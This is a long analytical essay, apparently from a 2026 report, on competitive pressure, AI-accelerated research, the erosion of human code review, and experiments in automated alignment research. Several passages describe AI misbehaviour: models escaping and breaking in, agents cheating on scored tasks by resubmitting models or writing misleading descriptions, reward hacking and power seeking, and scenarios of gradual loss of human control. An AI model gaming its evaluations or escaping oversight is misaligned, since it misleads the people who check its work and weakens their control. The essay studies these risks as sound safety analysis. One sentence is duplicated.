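The central figure depends heavily on the method. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index gives 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gives 1.4. The index also covers only tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

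Outsiders can't judge much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

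McCandlish may well be right, but the redactions are a clear case of rivalry hindering diagnosis, and here there are both safety and commercial reasons for the same secrecy. Ajeya Cotra of METR says in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic already seems to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy.

, Ajeya Cotra of METR says that Anthropic already seems to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy.

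Over a year, a six-week delay would offset only part of a doubling in speed. At double speed, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. If all progress stopped for six weeks of that year, it would still make 92 weeks' worth. The finding doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, because he had named faster progress as a reason for slowing down, and METR's review ended before the delay began.

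Doubling the pace also halves the time for corrections if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. The 36-month takeoff in the earlier example would last 18 months, leaving time for one 18-month correction loop instead of two.

### How investors reacted

A listed company would find it harder to pause if investors punished caution. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, the shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

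This rise is not good evidence that investors rewarded the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month, so investors had known about it for five weeks. The index provider MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy them. The price was only about 8 per cent higher early in the day. The shares had been volatile all along, falling below the offer price of $83 the week before and recovering to about $92 before the essay appeared.

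So the evidence shows only that investors didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. They might react differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

### Weeks of delay between companies months apart

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Almost a week | A warning from safety staff |
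| Anthropic | General release of Mythos (2026) | February to June | Signs that it could find serious software faults |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models (August 2026) | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Some riskier training (August 2026) | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| OpenAI | Most work on its most capable models (September 2026) | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Another escape |
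| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (October 2026) | Shelved | Failed internal tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model (November 2026) | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Frontier developers stopped several times in 2026, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. These cases disprove the strongest version of the argument from competition, that the risk of being overtaken by a rival always keeps developers from stopping. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, according to Tech Trenches. That hold lasted about four months, long enough for one three-month correction loop but not for a 12-month one.

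A weaker version of the argument could still be true. Nearly all the pauses followed a failure or a worrying test, and most of those whose length is known lasted weeks. Companies that are a few months apart seem able to tolerate delays of roughly that length. Nobody has yet seen what a frontier developer does when a repair takes longer than its lead over competitors, which is the case that matters most to the argument.

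Most of the record also comes from the companies themselves. Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and was using its computers for the next stage of work, as it would have anyway. Others replied that moving so many researchers to safety is costly, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches scorns the whole announcement but accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But no outsider had seen the original November date.

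Critics also dispute the motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. Albergotti (2025) judged the company's leaders sincere in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Freedom Bunker reported that after the second essay Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, complained that established developers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies, so this complaint is weaker for small firms, but not for a firm that wants to catch up with the leaders.

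Sincere leaders can also have commercial motives, and a rule that binds everyone would suit a company that wants to slow down without falling behind its competitors. Motives matter less if someone can verify what the company does. An embedded evaluator could check when Anthropic starts pretraining in January and whether it keeps its new models out of capabilities research for the full 14 days.

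## Delegation to AI systems under economic pressure

Anthropic's 14-day wait starts and ends on known dates, but delegation usually happens gradually. In January, an engineer may read every line of code an AI model writes, in June half of the lines, and in December only the test results. Nobody decided to give up control, but the engineer now has fewer chances to notice a fault.

Delegation also makes faults harder to diagnose, because people who stop doing a job lose the skill and new staff may never learn it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding the library, reading code and finding errors than those who didn't. If a company that has let its experts go withdraws a faulty AI system, it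 will produce less until it has replaced those experts, while its rivals keep their systems running.

### Three accounts of a gradual loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expects AI systems to become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profits or low crime figures. These goals then drift away from what people wanted. For example, a police force could lower the number of complaints it receives by suppressing them. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the problems become too complex for unaided people to correct, so they delegate the corrections to AI systems too, and judge those corrections by measures that can also drift from what people want.

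Christiano expects that if a country tries to stop delegating to AI systems, it will fall behind its competitors economically and militarily. There may also be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while.

In the second half of Christiano's account, some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as they depend on people. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them fail together and people can't recover. Christiano adds that warning signs may not prevent this, because companies that are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into paying for stronger protection.

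*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which competition is the main cause of delegation to AI. Companies that don't buy software to manage their staff fall behind those that do. The most automated companies form a "production web", trading with one another faster than regulators can follow. Countries with loose rules boom, so stricter countries relax theirs. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that enforcing one would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

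Critch tells several versions of this story, varying which jobs companies automate first and whether the banks keep up, and they all end the same way. He calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it continues no matter who carries out each step. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI system wouldn't stop such a process, because another company would take over its role. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as align individual systems.

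One objection to the production web scenario is that a fully automated company could still serve its owners. If aligned AI systems work as well as misaligned ones, a company can delegate everything to aligned systems without falling behind its rivals. The scenario then depends on either a high alignment tax, meaning that using aligned systems puts a company at a large disadvantage, or owners who can't tell whether their systems are aligned.

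*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions wouldn't be enough. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 per cent of US economic output goes to pay for labour. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits might come to resemble states that live off oil, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Strikes and protests, which are among the ways a society corrects its mistakes, would lose much of their force.

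Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to competitors that don't, and they expect states to face the same pressure from other states. Voters could try to resist, but companies that had grown rich from automation could use the money to lobby against them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for some of the work, those people would keep some bargaining power. Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues also describe what could happen without estimating how quickly it would happen or how likely it is. But all three assume that competition makes checking AI systems' work too expensive, and researchers have begun to measure what happens to such checks in real workplaces.

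### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges it. The company came close to the target in the tenth month.

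| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Given this growth and the shares in the table, the number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

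He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Reversals are also a weak test of quality when people check code less closely, because developers reverse a change only after someone has found a problem with it.

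The developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't establish exactly how much of the increase AI caused. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They consider even this estimate closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools. The gain in the company's older code was small and not statistically significant.

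The study measures only pressure from a boss, not from rival companies, but it does show why a company might stop waiting for human reviewers. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging, and late in the study the company began letting AI systems review and approve some changes automatically.

To return to the old workload per reviewer, the company would need about twice as many reviewers or half as many pull requests. It still employs people who could do the reviewing, so it can reverse the decision to automate reviews. But if a competitor kept its automated reviews, the company would have to pay for the extra reviewers or make changes half as fast as the competitor.

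### More code and the same amount of attention

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but the number of comments they wrote per line fell to 46 per cent of its 2024 level for this code, and to 36 per cent for code that did show traces of AI.

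Reviewers seem to have written perhaps 10 to 30 per cent more comments in total, on nearly three times as much code. This is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the growth in code by the fall in the comment rate. Fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean less careful review, since AI models may write longer code for the same task, or code with fewer obvious mistakes.

Human review fell most for 42 accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume, not by AI use, but these accounts are the closest thing in the data to many AI agents working with little supervision.

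In both studies, people still check the output, but there is now more of it than they have time to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers check much of the rest. Neither study measured what AI reviewers miss that people would have caught, so it is unclear whether some checks have been lost in the shift.

### Delegation inside the AI developers

AI developers have delegated more of their work to AI than most companies have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google and OpenAI also say that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and a person may still have chosen the task and reviewed the code that AI wrote.

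Anthropic uses a separate measure for research and development as a whole, and says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work as of August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that work can meet this definition even if the person who approves it does not understand it.

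Anthropic also says that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. That could mean Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he "barely" looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are losing the ability to take real ownership of research done by models. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These remarks can't show how common this loss of understanding is, but it would make a fault hard to diagnose.

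Automated review catches some faults that people overlook. Anthropic ran its AI reviewer, Claude, on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. But the test used only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show how often Claude would miss bugs that people normally catch.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at the company. The bottleneck is reassuring in one way, because work still has to wait for a person. But waiting slows development, and a developer with a lead of a few weeks has a strong reason to shorten the review. Doing so could cause more harm than at an ordinary software company, since an undetected fault in training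 code can end up in the next model.

### Slower delegation elsewhere

Fortune (2026) reported much lower shares of AI-written code outside the leading developers. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30 per cent in April 2025, and a study published in January 2026 estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub. These numbers are older than Anthropic's, so the gap may have narrowed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported a survey in which a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change.

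In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow. Organisations have to change their procedures before a new technology becomes useful, as factories did over several decades with electricity. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also want evidence that a system is reliable before they let it make decisions. On this view, companies that delegate recklessly often lose out to more careful competitors. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its business after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, while its more careful rival Waymo kept expanding.

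Some of the data fit this argument. The Stanford report finds that AI raises productivity most in structured work whose results are easy to monitor, which is where a cautious company would start. The company that He and colleagues studied also gained most in its newer code. But businesses that adopt AI often hand over whole tasks. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on its website, although these businesses were early adopters.

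The argument works less well when a failure is hard to see. It is obvious when a car hits someone, but a subtle flaw in a program may go unnoticed for years. Managers at the company that He and colleagues describe could reasonably conclude from its steady rate of reversals that AI had proved reliable enough to need less human review. Companies may therefore wait for evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and still delegate too much, because the evidence covers only the faults already found. Slow adoption by ordinary firms also gives little protection against mistakes at the few companies that build frontier models.

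Companies may find it harder over time to take work back from AI systems. According to the Stanford report, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024. AI may not be the main reason, but if companies keep hiring fewer beginners, they will later have fewer experienced people who can review an AI system's work or do it themselves.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this loss. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without an AI system's help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until they could. If staff failed to understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand only 5 per cent, the same chance would require 90 audits.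 No frontier developer has tried such audits. Bodkin and colleagues think the audits would best withstand competitive pressure if they were compulsory for every company.

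## Experiments on AI-assisted alignment

Delegating work to AI can weaken people's checks on it, but the best reply to the argument from competition also depends on delegation. If AI speeds up capabilities research, it may speed up alignment research too. Developers could then diagnose and repair a failure in weeks instead of months, and a short takeoff could fit as many correction loops as a long one without AI's help. In 2026 several groups tested whether AI systems can do alignment research. The systems did well on problems that a benchmark can score and badly on open-ended research questions.

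### From Leike's proposal to two feedback loops

In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed first building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research, and letting it help with the rest, instead of trying to align superintelligence directly. OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, set up a team called Superalignment. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and solve the main technical problems within four years, but it lasted only ten months.

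In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely help make the next ones safe. These safe systems could do alignment research, estimate risks, secure computers against rogue AI, or help rivals verify an agreement to slow down. People are safe as long as the second loop outpaces the first or restrains it.

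Carlsmith thinks the best time to slow down is a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety research but can't yet overpower people. In an earlier pause, people would have to do most of the research themselves, while in a later one they would be working with systems that might take over. He admits that the sweet spot may not exist or may not last long. He also says that a developer who races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to slow down at the last second deserves scepticism.

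MIRI's leaders disagree with the whole approach. As Carlsmith understands them, they think that AI labour will be useless or unsafe until alignment has made radical progress, and that unenhanced human researchers can't make that progress either. They would want a long global pause while people find ways to enhance human intelligence.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best people should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. So if people could align a superintelligence without AI help, they could also align this system. He is more hopeful about automating empirical research, which experiments can check, than conceptual research, which people can often check only by thinking about it. But he expects automated experiments to help with conceptual research too, for example by testing ways to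 detect a deceptive model.

His list of what could go wrong includes two ordinary problems: a lack of time, and a lack of money, staff or computing power. He considers both extremely serious and says he has no "fancy responses" to them. Competition would also be more likely to cause these two problems than any others on the list.

### Ten failures that a benchmark can score

The first experiments dealt with narrow problems. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced several faults in language models, including political bias, with little human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising a superhuman system. The team included Leike, who had moved to Anthropic.

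The goal of that experiment was to close the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the performance the strong model could reach if trained on correct answers. In *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, Jengar (2026) reports that human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97 per cent in five days, for $18,000.

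*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten alignment failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
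| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States, under pressure, something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
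| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an automatic evaluator scored the result. The rules forbade agents to train the model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, so that it couldn't improve by imitating one.

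A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes. Training that raises a model's result from 40 to 70 per cent closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third gets 43 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 63.

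In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements persisted when Petri, an auditing tool, tested the models in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

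The main experiment used small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, but the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The check for lost abilities was fairly lenient. It covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and a method failed only if the trained model did worse by more than the margin of error.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

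Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person submitted a design and never found out how it scored, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If all the methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

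Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it is. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average of all the proposals from six people, while the agents' figure includes only the best method from each run. Claude's best method on deception was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

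The agents' low cost matters more than their win. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. One person paid for the full eight hours costs $1,200. A company could therefore get 150 tested methods for less than the price of one untested idea, and then have people refine the best ones.

The agents sped up only part of the correction loop. Someone had already noticed each failure, defined it and built several benchmarks for it, which can take years. The study's title on Anthropic's blog is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

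### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

AI-assisted alignment will keep working only if each model can help align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on Petri's tests for the ten failures, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent.

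Anthropic says the winning solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure. That comparison overstates the gain, because the normal procedure has to address far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 had also been improving its solution using the same kind of test that measured its success. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last after further training on other tasks.

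The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch index, a gap of about two months of progress at the recent pace of OpenAI's models. The result is encouraging for a slow takeoff, in which each model is only slightly stronger than the last, but it is much weaker evidence about a sudden jump.

### Research without a score to improve

Alignment researchers often have no benchmark for judging whether an idea is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and chips for experiments.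 Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was impressive, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines by themselves. People only had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

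The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the negative results as important findings. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent, although their drafts didn't meet their own standard.

Copies of the model acting as reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts, for many of the same reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with it.

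Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the world slowly, but the team published the reviews so others could judge them. Developers have since released stronger models than the two the study tested.

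Still, Chen and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. An agent with a score to improve can make 150 attempts and keep the best one, but an agent without a score has to recognise a bad idea itself. Repairing a known fault is often like the scored task, while diagnosing an unfamiliar one is more like the unscored one. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, investigators had to work out what the agents had been trying to do before anyone could design a test for it.

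### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people to align the next. If the agents and their human colleagues can't find a way to align the next one, the harm is limited because everyone knows they have failed. But if they find a wrong answer that looks right, people will build the next agent in the mistaken belief that it's safe. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

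Carlsmith points out that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the person, such as whether the person is honestly trying to get it right. They have less evidence of that kind about an AI system. Carlsmith takes some comfort that companies face similar problems when they automate other kinds of research, so they will work hard to solve them. But the solutions may arrive too late, and errors in other fields may matter less.

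Having AI systems check one another's work helps less if they share weaknesses. Suppose that 5 per cent of an AI system's research results contain a serious error, and that an AI checker with unrelated weaknesses misses one error in ten. Then 0.5 per cent of all results will contain an error that gets through. But if the checker shares the weaknesses behind half of the errors, and so misses all of that half and one in ten of the rest, the figure is 2.75 per cent, more than five times as high. A checker from another company might have different weaknesses, but a developer may not want to show its unreleased work to a rival's model.

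In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor. It flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Others involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, or descriptions meant to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

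The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that Claude recognised in its own work. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

Teams of agents may be less trustworthy than single agents. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study in which teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to use teams because they are more effective. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents working on sycophancy from reading each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23 to 17 per cent, though this was a single run.

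Some checks also take time however good the researcher is. 150 attempts at half an hour each need 75 hours of training on one chip. But a failure may show up only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to test 150 methods. More chips would shorten this, but the company would have to take them from something else. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

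### Where a fivefold speed-up would go

Even if these problems turn out to be manageable, a developer still has to decide how much of its AI labour to spend on safety. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 90 working on capabilities and 10 on safety, and would build a dangerously capable system after three years. By then it would have done 270 researcher-years of capabilities work and 30 of safety work.

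If AI multiplies everyone's output by five, the dangerous system arrives after 7.2 months. The safety team now does 50 researcher-years of work a year, so it completes 30 in that time, as many as before. The ratio of safety to capability work is still 1 to 9. In general, if the dangerous system requires C researcher-years of capability work and safety gets a share s of all research, the safety work done before the system arrives is C × s/(1 − s), which increases with safety's share but doesn't depend on the speed-up.

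| Share of research spent on safety | Ratio of safety to capability work | Safety work done in time (researcher-years) | Time until the dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 14 | 6.8 months |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 30 | 7.2 months |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 68 | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 270 | 13 months |

Raising the share for safety from 10 to 20 per cent more than doubles the safety work and delays the company by about four weeks, which is more than half of the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. A company can shift AI labour much more easily than human labour. An alignment researcher may refuse to work on capabilities, or resign, but a company can give a copy of a model a new task in seconds. Companies would then set the share from week to week in response to competitive pressure.

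The need for safety work can become a reason to hurry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. He added that this mustn't become "an excuse for recklessness".

The calculation assumes that AI speeds up all research equally. If part of a correction loop must run at human speed, safety falls behind even when its share stays the same. Suppose a 12-month loop consists of eight months of research and four months for people to judge the repair and see how it works in practice. A fivefold speed-up shortens the research to 1.6 months and the loop to 5.6. The 36-month takeoff from the earlier example shrinks to 7.2 months, which leaves time for only one correction instead of three.

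Capability research also has slow steps, which would leave more time to correct mistakes. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says that computing power also limits progress. If AI only doubled the speed of capability research, the takeoff would last 18 months, enough for three correction loops of 5.6 months each. Whether AI increases or reduces the number of chances to correct mistakes therefore depends on whether alignment or capability research has more steps that AI can't speed up. Agents do best where results are easy to score, so AI will probably speed up capability research more.

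AI-assisted alignment also makes pacing more worthwhile. In the example, three corrections would take 36 months without AI's help and just under 17 months with it, so a pause of a given length achieves about twice as much. But 17 months is still almost ten months longer than the 7.2-month takeoff. As Carlsmith says, the amount of time available matters even if AI systems do nearly all the alignment work.

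### How much computing power safety gets

When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the company never delivered it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

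The team's influence may have suffered from a quarrel among OpenAI's leaders as well as from competition and the demands of new products. Five of Fortune's sources said the team's problems grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share would have shrunk quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that the company's computing power was equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips, which would have been 5 per cent of the total in 2024 and just over 1 per cent in 2025. To keep pace with capabilities, a promise would have to be for a share of current computing power.

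OpenAI gave another figure of 20 per cent in 2026, this time for monitoring its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company now has AI systems read the reasoning of its most capable models and investigate anything suspicious. This adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it monitors, but if the monitored models used a quarter of its computing power, the monitoring would take an extra 5 per cent of the total.

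This is a far larger overhead than the 1 per cent that Anthropic estimates for its latest classifiers, so OpenAI has shown that it will accept a substantial alignment tax for some purposes. Monitoring helps people notice failures, but spending on it does not fund research into why they happen.

Anthropic has given a headcount instead. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work from the teams that train and run its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Headcounts become less informative as AI does more of the research, because ten people with thousands of chips may get more done than a hundred with only a few. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could find out how much computing power the safety teams actually get.
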